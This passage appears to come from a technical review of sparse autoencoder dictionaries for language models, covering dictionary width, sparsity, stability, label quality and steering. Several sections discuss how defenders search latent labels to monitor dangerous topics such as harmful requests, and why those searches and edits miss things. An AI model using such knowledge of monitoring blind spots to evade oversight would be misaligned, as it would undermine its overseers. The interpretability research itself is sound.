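A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions, so many of its latents may contain information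 that is not in their components.

There may therefore be no width at which a dictionary is both complete and made up of entries that can't be broken down further. Someone searching for a general concept might find it in a narrow dictionary but only find it combined with other concepts in a wide one. Latents in wide dictionaries also tend to miss more of the text that matches their concept. Searching at several widths makes sense, though it gives a person more entries to check.

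Width has no consistent effect on a dictionary's stability across random seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues made dictionaries four times wider, the unstable share of the dictionary fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of latents active per input, has a correct value, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off, since fewer active latents make a dictionary easier to read and more give a better reconstruction.

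Suppose an activation contains only feature A on 40% of inputs, both A and B on another 40%, and neither on the rest, always at strength 1. The SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along A is perfect when A is alone but misses B completely when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A latent that points along 0.6A + 0.4B has an error of 0.308 when A is alone and 0.077 when both are present. Its average is

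$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$$

The mixed latent reconstructs the data better, so training favours it over the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same thing with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so anyone who compared the two on sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected the correct one.

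When the L0 was too low, every latent mixed in other features, with a positive sign for those that tend to occur with its own feature and a negative sign for those that rarely do. A latent for French poetry might therefore include a small negative component for Harry Potter. Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. If training started with too low an L0, raising it partway through didn't fully repair the dictionary.

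Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average similarity between latents' directions, which rises when many latents contain a bit of the same feature. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the estimate from this measure was an L0 of about 200 to 250, and sparse probes also worked best near there. Most public dictionaries they checked, across various models, had an L0 below 100. The measure changes little over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

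A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they have found the model's features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of stable latents fell from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80. If GPT-2's correct L0 is also near 200, the settings that gave the most reproducible dictionaries probably mixed concepts the most. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

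### Training for consistency

Some designs are much more stable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several at a similar L0 on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

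The L1 dictionary has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty for large weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, this raised the share of working latents common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the latents stopped working, and in the dictionary they examined most closely only 1,699 of 16,384 were left. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than their share, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. This makes the penalty a poor choice for someone who wants to find every weak point, though it could suit someone who wants a short, reliable list.

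Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, uses sparse coding, a search for the best latents for each activation, much like the one that Engels and colleagues had tried on finished dictionaries with little benefit:

$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}\,a - b_{dec}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

Choi and colleagues used the search throughout training, so that better estimates of the strengths could also improve the directions.

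On Pythia-160M, the search alone left 9,767 of 12,288 latents permanently inactive. To fix this, the researchers recalculated the strengths of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty, which otherwise makes them too small. They also penalised latents that were active together and pointed in similar directions, which removed thousands of duplicates.

ConSDL recovered the known features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings tested, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. In tests on two language models and two vision models, matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84. That was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The strengths of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78, 13.3% higher than the best alternative.

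In the artificial data, methods that gave more consistent dictionaries also tended to recover more of the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. This is a good sign for ConSDL, but all of that data consisted of sparse sums of directions, and real activations may not have that structure. ConSDL is also slower to train. The two language models used were GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which are tiny by current standards. Sparse probes on ConSDL's latents did about as well as those on ordinary SAE latents, so the extra consistency didn't make known concepts easier to detect.

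### Estimating the size of the full list

The overlap between two dictionaries suggests a way to estimate how many entries exist in total. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake probably contains many more fish than anyone has caught. The estimate is

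$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two batches and $m$ is the number of fish in both.

As an illustration, take two lists of 131,072 latents with a 30% overlap, like those for Llama 3 8B. They have about 39,322 entries in common, so

$$N = \frac{131{,}072^2}{39{,}322} \approx 437{,}000$$

The two lists together contain about 223,000 different entries, so roughly half of the estimated total would be in neither.

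This assumes that every entry is equally likely to appear in each list, but the results for Pythia-160M contradict that. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on this model. If every latent had a 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight dictionaries, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be unique to one dictionary, but they found that about 35% were.

The formula would also give a total of about 78,000 entries for Pythia-160M, but the nine dictionaries already contain more different entries than that. On average, 58% of the second dictionary's latents have no match in the first, and 35% of the ninth's have no match in the first eight. Even if the share of unmatched latents had dropped to 35% with the third dictionary and stayed there, the nine would contain about 132,000 different entries.

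The estimate is too low when some entries are much easier to learn than others. Suppose that 30,000 of the Llama entries appear in every dictionary and the rest are all equally hard to find. The same overlap would then mean that each of the rest has only about a 9% chance of appearing in any given dictionary, and the total would be about 1.1 million. Entries that no SAE learns would add to that total, and we couldn't detect them by comparing the two lists.

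But the estimate is too high if many unmatched latents are different axes for the same region. If half of them were, the real overlap would be 65% and the total only about 202,000. The estimate would also be too high if many entries were combinations like the Einstein latent. So 437,000 could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, and it is an estimate of possible dictionary entries, not of features of the model.

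### Pooling several dictionaries

Someone with enough computing power could train several dictionaries and combine them. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways. The simpler one trains SAEs from different seeds and averages their reconstructions, which is equivalent to joining their latents into one dictionary. Features that every SAE finds then appear many times. The other method, boosting, trains each new SAE on the error left by the earlier ones. That should produce fewer duplicates, but the SAEs have to be trained and run one after another.

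On three small language models, the combined dictionaries reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with the same total number of latents. Someone looking for missing concepts may therefore find more of them by splitting a fixed number of latents across several dictionaries than by putting them all in one very wide dictionary. But better reconstruction doesn't show that the extra latents represent rare concepts.

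Pooling dictionaries trained with different seeds doesn't seem to produce a complete one. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the ninth dictionary still added about 11,500 entries that the others lacked. The curve that best fitted the number of new entries levels off above zero, so each further dictionary would keep adding some. Each SAE also trains on the same data with the same loss, so a concept too rare for one to learn is probably too rare for the rest. Training on different text seems more likely to help with such concepts than changing the seed.

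Training nine dictionaries for one layer of a small model takes a manageable amount of computing. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and at that rate nine would take about 108 hours on one graphics processor. Checking the entries could take more work. After duplicates are removed, the nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M would still have at least four times as many entries as one dictionary, and many of the additional entries would probably describe fragments of words.

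Gerasimov and colleagues removed duplicates from the pool and kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. A defender who wants to monitor reproducible latents might prefer it. But someone searching for rare weak points may need the latents that appear in only one dictionary, most of which this method discards.

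## How entries get their labels, and how labels mislead

People usually look for a topic in a large dictionary by searching its labels. If a latent's label describes something else, the latent is hard to find among a million others, even if it fires reliably. The usual tests of a label miss several kinds of mistake.

### From activating text to a score

Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure when they compared dictionaries. They picked 200 latents from each one and collected up to 15 of the passages that activated each latent most strongly. GPT-4o-mini read these passages and wrote a short label, such as "math expressions". A separate GPT-4o-mini then used the label to guess which of 100 test passages activated the latent. Fifty of them did, at various strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that did not. The label's score was the share of correct guesses, so random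 guessing would score 0.5.

This kind of test is called detection. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe two common alternatives in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In fuzzing, the model judges whether one highlighted token activates the latent. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on a given token, which takes more computation and a more capable model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored labels by the rank correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where guessing gives about 0. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor on Korznikov's test but much better on DeepMind's.

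A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the latent has no pattern to describe. To tell which, Paulo and Belrose left out the label and showed a judge five passages, four that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers acted as judges on 56 latents from SAEs for a very small language model, they were right 65% of the time, and only about one latent in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.85. Most of these latents had a pattern a person could recognise, even if nobody could put it into a short phrase.

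### What the strongest examples hide

A label summarises passages on which the latent fired, so it can't show which similar passages the latent misses. The detection test rarely reveals these misses either. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is a harmful request, and a latent fires on only half of those requests. The labelling model sees 15 passages on which the latent fired and writes "harmful requests". In the test, all 50 activating passages fit the label. The label's score drops only if one of the 50 silent passages is a harmful request that the latent missed, and each has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one. About 39 tests out of 40 would contain no such passage, and in those the label could get a perfect score.

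The same arithmetic makes overly broad labels hard to catch. If the latent fires only on requests about one kind of fraud, the label "harmful requests" still fits every activating passage, and the random passages will rarely include other kinds of harmful requests.

The strongest examples can also differ from the rest. In the odd-one-out test, people were right 78% of the time on passages from the top tenth of activation strengths, compared with 65% overall. Paulo and Belrose also mixed one passage from the weakest tenth with four from the strongest, all of which activated the latent. If strength made no difference to meaning, a judge would pick out the weak passage about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did so 51% of the time. A label based on the top 15 passages may therefore be a poor fit for the far more numerous weaker activations.

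In preliminary experiments for their sensitivity test, Tian and colleagues asked a model to imitate passages that activate a latent. When they also gave the model automatically generated labels, the text it wrote was less likely to activate the latent. From reading samples, they think some labels were too general and imprecise.

### Kinds of wrong label

Many public labels come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries along with machine-written descriptions. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 200 randomly chosen Neuronpedia entries from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with about 262,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top passages shared no clear pattern. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one.

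The figure comes from 200 latents in one layer, and with sampling error alone, the true value could be from about 8% to 17%. It is also much less encouraging than the odd-one-out results, which came from a far smaller model and dictionary. A person who reads the top passages may also miss a pattern that depends on distant context. But these limits do not easily explain the even split among the 45 clear latents, which should be the easiest to label.

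Some labels are too broad. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, describe a latent in Gemma-2-9B that Neuronpedia labels as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. They had a model write text to fit that label, and the latent did not fire on a passage about HTML. It fired at a strength of about 136 on a passage about the core library of Dart, a programming language, compared with a maximum of about 81 in Neuronpedia's stored examples.

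A label can also mislead by leaving out a condition. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but did not fire at all on the French translation. The label is true of the examples but doesn't mention that the latent depends on the language.

Other labels name a pattern that the latent doesn't follow. GPT-5 described one latent in Llama-3.1-8B as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. He et al. found that it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so GPT-5's label fits the examples, but the grammar seems to be a coincidence.

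A label can also miss the subject completely. For a task about Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that ranked a random Italian example above a random other example 98.9% of the time. GPT-4o's description of it was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the examples that activated it most strongly happened to include Italian researchers, though the paper doesn't explain the error.

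### One description for many latents

An accurate label may still fit several latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents.

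McCann measures how well the labels identify latents by

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $N$ is the number of latents and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. Picking one latent out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits, which leaves 2.85. That is like narrowing the choice down to about seven latents.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for someone searching a single dictionary. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing 2.85 bits, and the 15 most common labels all concern grammar or pronouns, so the collection leans towards one subject. The 101 latents also come from at least 18 places across two models, so a single dictionary would contain no more than about six of them on average.

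Machine-written labels can also describe latents with dissimilar directions in similar terms. He et al. measured how often this happened among 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.7% for labels that Claude wrote.

Detection scores don't reveal when two latents share a label, because they test each latent separately against mostly unrelated text. If two latents both fire on plural nouns, one in algebra and the other in ordinary prose, "plural nouns" can score well for both. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which measures how well a judge can use a latent's label to tell passages that activate only that latent from passages that activate only one of its neighbours, the latents that tend to fire on the same text. A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test at scale, and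 estimates that it would need about 32 times as many judgements as detection.

Shared labels mostly mean extra work for a searcher. Searching for "plural nouns" would return every latent with that label. Stopping after the first one is risky, because it may be active only in algebra.

### Inputs and outputs

Most labels describe the text that activates a latent, but someone looking for weak points also wants to know what the latent makes the model do. The two can differ even in simple cases. In the hand-labelled collection, some latents labelled "plural nouns" activate on plural nouns but, according to the notes, help to predict "are" or "were" as the next word.

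*Output-centric* labelling describes a latent by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) introduces two such methods and compares them with the usual one, which uses the inputs that activate the latent most strongly. Their descriptions are often more abstract than input-based ones. Combining all three methods gave the best predictions of both what activates a latent and how it affects the output.

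A latent's effect on the output may be hard to describe late in a model. He and colleagues found that in the last third of Gemma-2-9B's layers, their labels still scored above 80% at identifying activating text, while their scores for effects on the output kept falling. A single score can't capture both, and *FADE* (2025) argues for four separate measures, which it calls clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Together they cover the description itself, how the latent responds to examples of the described concept, and the latent's causal role in the output. *FADE* found that methods built around one measure often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions.

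### Why a high average score proves little

Korznikov and colleagues used the detection test to check whether good scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They trained three kinds of partly random dictionary:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps the encoder weights random, so chance largely determines what each latent responds to.
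- A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of where they started.

The soft-frozen dictionaries came closest to the fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 with the BatchTopK design. Many of the best-scoring latents in the partly random dictionaries had sensible descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the soft-frozen dictionaries can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very close match. The encoder can also learn which text each latent responds to. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The test can therefore detect a bad dictionary, but it barely distinguishes a fully trained one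 from one whose directions are mostly random.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

A likely reason is that even an untrained model gives each token its own vector. An SAE can then learn a latent for the word "Paris". A labelling model can correctly describe the text that activates this latent, but the label doesn't show what the original model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on randomised models, and measuring how abstract the latents are.

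Averages have another flaw, which Smith and colleagues pointed out. Most studies average the score over latents, so a latent that fires on every second token counts the same as one that fires once in a million tokens. They suggest weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

In an extreme case like the one they describe, 99,000 latents each detect a particular pair of words, and 1,000 others do the rest of the reconstruction. Suppose the word-pair latents score 1 and each fire on 1 token in 100,000, while the others score 0 and each fire on half of all tokens. The ordinary average score is 0.99. But on a typical token, about one word-pair latent and 500 uninterpretable ones are active, so the average weighted by firing frequency is about 0.002.

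Real dictionaries show a milder version of this. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. As the number of active latents rose, unweighted average interpretability showed no clear pattern, but the weighted average mostly fell. In the JumpReLU SAEs they examined more closely, the latents that fired most often were the hardest to interpret. Changing the training penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. They warn that this change might only split an uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often, and that the frequent latents may be meaningful in ways nobody yet understands.

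Weighting by frequency helps someone understand a typical token. It is a poor guide for someone looking for rare weak points, because one latent that fires on 1 token in 10 counts as much as a million latents that each fire on 1 token in 10 million. That person needs to know how accurate the labels are on the subjects they search for, which neither average measures.

### Newer labelling methods

The simplest improvement is to use a better model to write the labels. *FADE* found that larger models and more examples both helped. He and colleagues measured how much by having a model write text from each label and counting how often the text activated the latent. They compared Neuronpedia's default labels, by GPT-4o-mini, with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and with their own method, SAEExplainer. They tested two layers of each model:

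| Model and layer | Default | Claude | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, first layer tested | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, second layer tested | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first layer tested | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second layer tested | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, first layer tested | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
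| Gemma-2-27B, second layer tested | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

In the two smaller models, most of the gain came from switching to a stronger labelling model. Text generated from even the best labels activated the latent only 27% to 58% of the time. Some of these failures come from latents that don't activate on matching text, rather than from bad labels.

SAEExplainer is a language model that takes a latent's direction as input and writes a description. The researchers first train it on Neuronpedia's labels. For other latents, it then proposes several descriptions, another model writes text to fit each one, and the researchers measure how strongly the text activates the latent. They train SAEExplainer to prefer descriptions whose text activates the latent strongly over plausible ones whose text doesn't, and repeat the process once. The rate of similar descriptions for dissimilar latents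 was 3.7%, down from 15.9% with the default labels.

The training rewards a description for the strongest activation that any of its texts produces, so describing one reliable trigger can score as well as describing everything the latent responds to. This probably encourages specific labels, which help to tell latents apart but may leave out some of what a broad latent responds to.

Meng and colleagues also generate labels from directions alone. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 pairs of latents and labels, after filtering out labels that didn't match the evidence. The best version matched Neuronpedia's label for 52.3% of unseen latents that had passed the same filter, compared with 1.6% for the model without this training. The fine-tuned version also worked on another dictionary for the same layer without further training. The method doesn't need to search a large collection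 of text for examples, so it could help someone who has trained a new dictionary and has no labels for it.

Agreement with Neuronpedia's label is a generous standard, because the judge accepted a broader, narrower or closely associated concept as a match, and Neuronpedia's label might itself be wrong. The test also left out latents whose top passages had no clear pattern, so the results don't show how often a fluent label on one of them is right. These latents made up more than three quarters of the hand-checked sample.

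### Searching the labels for dangerous topics

A keyword search finds a latent only if its label contains the right word. A search for "Italy" would miss the latent that tracks Italy, because its label contains "scientific authors" instead. Likewise, a search for "poison" would miss a latent for requests about poisons if it were labeled "medical terminology".

The hand-checked sample allows a rough estimate of how many latents a keyword search would miss. Suppose 100 latents in a dictionary of 262,000 clearly track a dangerous topic, and 51% of them have accurate labels, the same share as among the clear latents in the sample. If all the accurate labels contain the keyword and none of the inaccurate ones do, the search finds 51 latents and misses 49. It would miss more if some accurate labels used synonyms, and fewer if some inaccurate labels contained the keyword.

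The search will also return latents that have nothing to do with the topic. In the sample, 88.5% of latents had no clear pattern or had an inaccurate label. At the same rate, the whole dictionary would have about 232,000 of them. If 1 in 2,000 of their labels mentioned the topic by mistake, they would add 116 false results, and only 51 of the 167 results would be right. At 1 in 10,000, there would be 23 false results, and about 69% of the results would be right. Nobody has measured this rate for dangerous topics, but even a low rate can produce more false results than correct ones, because so few latents in a large dictionary track any one topic.

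Feature splitting makes it easier to find at least one latent on a topic but harder to find all of them. If three latents cover a topic and each independently has a 51% chance of an accurate label, a search has an 88% chance of finding at least one and a 13% chance of finding all three. A defender who plans to monitor the topic needs all three, and also needs to know about conditions the labels leave out, such as the language of the text.

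A searcher can avoid relying on labels by running examples of the topic through the model and recording which latents fire, which is how Kantamneni and colleagues found the Italy latent. The results still depend on the exact text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to an input can alter which concepts an SAE identifies. Searching by example also works only for topics the searcher has already thought of.

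## From a labelled entry to the behaviour of a deployed model

A latent can have an accurate label and fire reliably without affecting the model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe an example from Anthropic's research in which researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active latents that both seemed to be about the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

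The ineffective latent turned out to feed into later latents about hex codes, the numerical codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code for green, suppressing that latent changed the answer to the code for blue. (Both latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the model's components compute.)

A latent may matter for one question and not for another about the same concept. If a latent is labelled "harmful requests", the label doesn't show whether the latent affects the model's refusals. To find out, a researcher has to edit the latent while the model runs and see whether the refusals change. Editing activations to change a model's behaviour is called steering.

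### Keeping the reconstruction error out of the result

The obvious way to edit a latent is to encode the activation, change one strength, and give the decoder's output to the rest of the model. But this also throws away the reconstruction error $e$. If $z'$ contains the edited strengths, the new activation is

$$W_{dec}\,z' + b_{dec} = x + W_{dec}(z' - z) - e$$

The term $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ is the intended edit. The term $-e$ removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, even if nobody changes a latent.

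The unintended change, losing the SAE's error, can easily be larger than the intended change of zeroing a latent. Suppose an activation's squared distance from the average is 100, and the SAE leaves 20% of that unexplained. The error then has a length of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If a latent has a strength of 2 and its direction has length 1, zeroing it moves the activation by only 2. A change in the model's answer might therefore come mostly from losing the error.

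Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping $e$ in place, which leaves the intended edit as the only change to the activation. Another option is to compare two runs that both use the reconstruction and differ only in the latent. This also isolates the latent's contribution, but in a model already missing part of its activation.

Neither method guarantees a realistic activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest also trying edits of the same size that should have no effect, using strengths that occur naturally, and checking for changes in unrelated behaviour.

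### Routes the model doesn't normally use

Even a careful edit can change the answer in the expected way without revealing how the model normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show this with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input into the model's run on another. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and outputs the same number:

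$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The number reaches the output through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also contains the number but has no connection to the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

Suppose the input is 1, and someone patches in the value from an input of 3 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as if $h_3$ had been copied from the other input. The patch produces this output by using the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which never happens on an ordinary input. Someone who looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that the network keeps its number along the patched direction.

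Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a network this small, the distinction partly depends on the choice of axes, so they looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences to complete, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right completion is "Mary". They searched inside one layer for a direction that controls which name the model prefers. Patching along it reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7% on average.

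However, patching all of that layer's hidden values at once slightly increased the preference for the right name. Removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output also cut the effect to 13.5%, although that part shouldn't matter if the model uses the direction.

The same removal had much less effect on patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. This patching reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and by 127.5% after it. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, so edits to their latents may be less prone to this problem.

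Experiments can also miss a latent that matters. Some parts of a model have little effect until another part fails, and then they perform its function. Suppose either of two latents is enough for a model to answer "Paris". Removing one at a time never changes the answer, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair would avoid this mistake, but a large dictionary has far too many pairs to test.

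### How well latents steer

The best-known test of steering is AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAEs with simpler ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its responses. Another language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency ($f$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for including the concept ($c$). The overall score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}$$

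If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, so a response that keeps repeating the word "hair" would fail even though it contains the concept.

Simply telling the model to include a concept worked far better than using SAEs, and so did LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Difference in means, which takes the average activation on text with the concept and subtracts the average on text without it, also worked better than SAEs.

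In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute much of this to the choice of latents. Researchers usually choose a latent by the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues instead boost the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, and measure how much more likely the words associated with the latent's direction become. They call this measure the output score.

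In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the layers tended to reflect the words the model was reading. Those in the last third tended to affect the words it wrote, and few latents did both. One latent fired strongly on "primary", but boosting it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Boosting a latent for "hair" by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

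Here are the AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B at two layers, with the last two rows from Arad and colleagues' own runs:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

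Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original result, but compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter. In the paper's wider sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, so the latent for a particular concept of interest may be among those removed.

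In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They matched latents to user tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. They also kept the reconstruction error, whereas the edit that Arad and colleagues describe drops it. For several sites, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better.

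Surprisingly, screening latents by output score helped only modestly. Latents with well-tested labels often affected the output, so labels may be a better guide to behaviour than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and ignored tags with few posts, which favours common topics. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, so part of the improvement is probably because their concepts were simpler.

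Other comparisons still favour working without a dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, which tests how well a method controls the language a model writes in. Difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Feature splitting may be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to work about equally well, so adding split latents to the selection could help.

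### Predicting which latents matter

Testing every latent by editing it takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights. They calculate which words each latent's direction makes more likely, and check whether the top ten form a coherent group, such as "frozen", "freezer" and "ice". On average, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed this check. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection.

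They then removed 100 passing latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the logit of each latent's top word. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before it calculates probabilities. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a passing latent had a larger effect than removing a failing latent of similar size. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for failing latents. If the other logits stay fixed, a change of 0.8 alters a word's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 0.02 alters them by 2%.

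This is good evidence that the weights can identify latents with a direct effect on particular words. The other three quarters may still have an effect, since some may change which earlier words the next layer attends to, and that wouldn't show up as a coherent group of words.

Goel and colleagues used the later latents that each latent feeds into. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in which only one changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked each group from most to least likely to contain the effective latent at the top. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5:

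| Information about each latent | Average rank of the effective latent |
| --- | --- |
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based on the text that people normally use to label a latent were hardly better than guessing. Later connections helped, but rankings that used all the available information were still far from reliable. Ten groups is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

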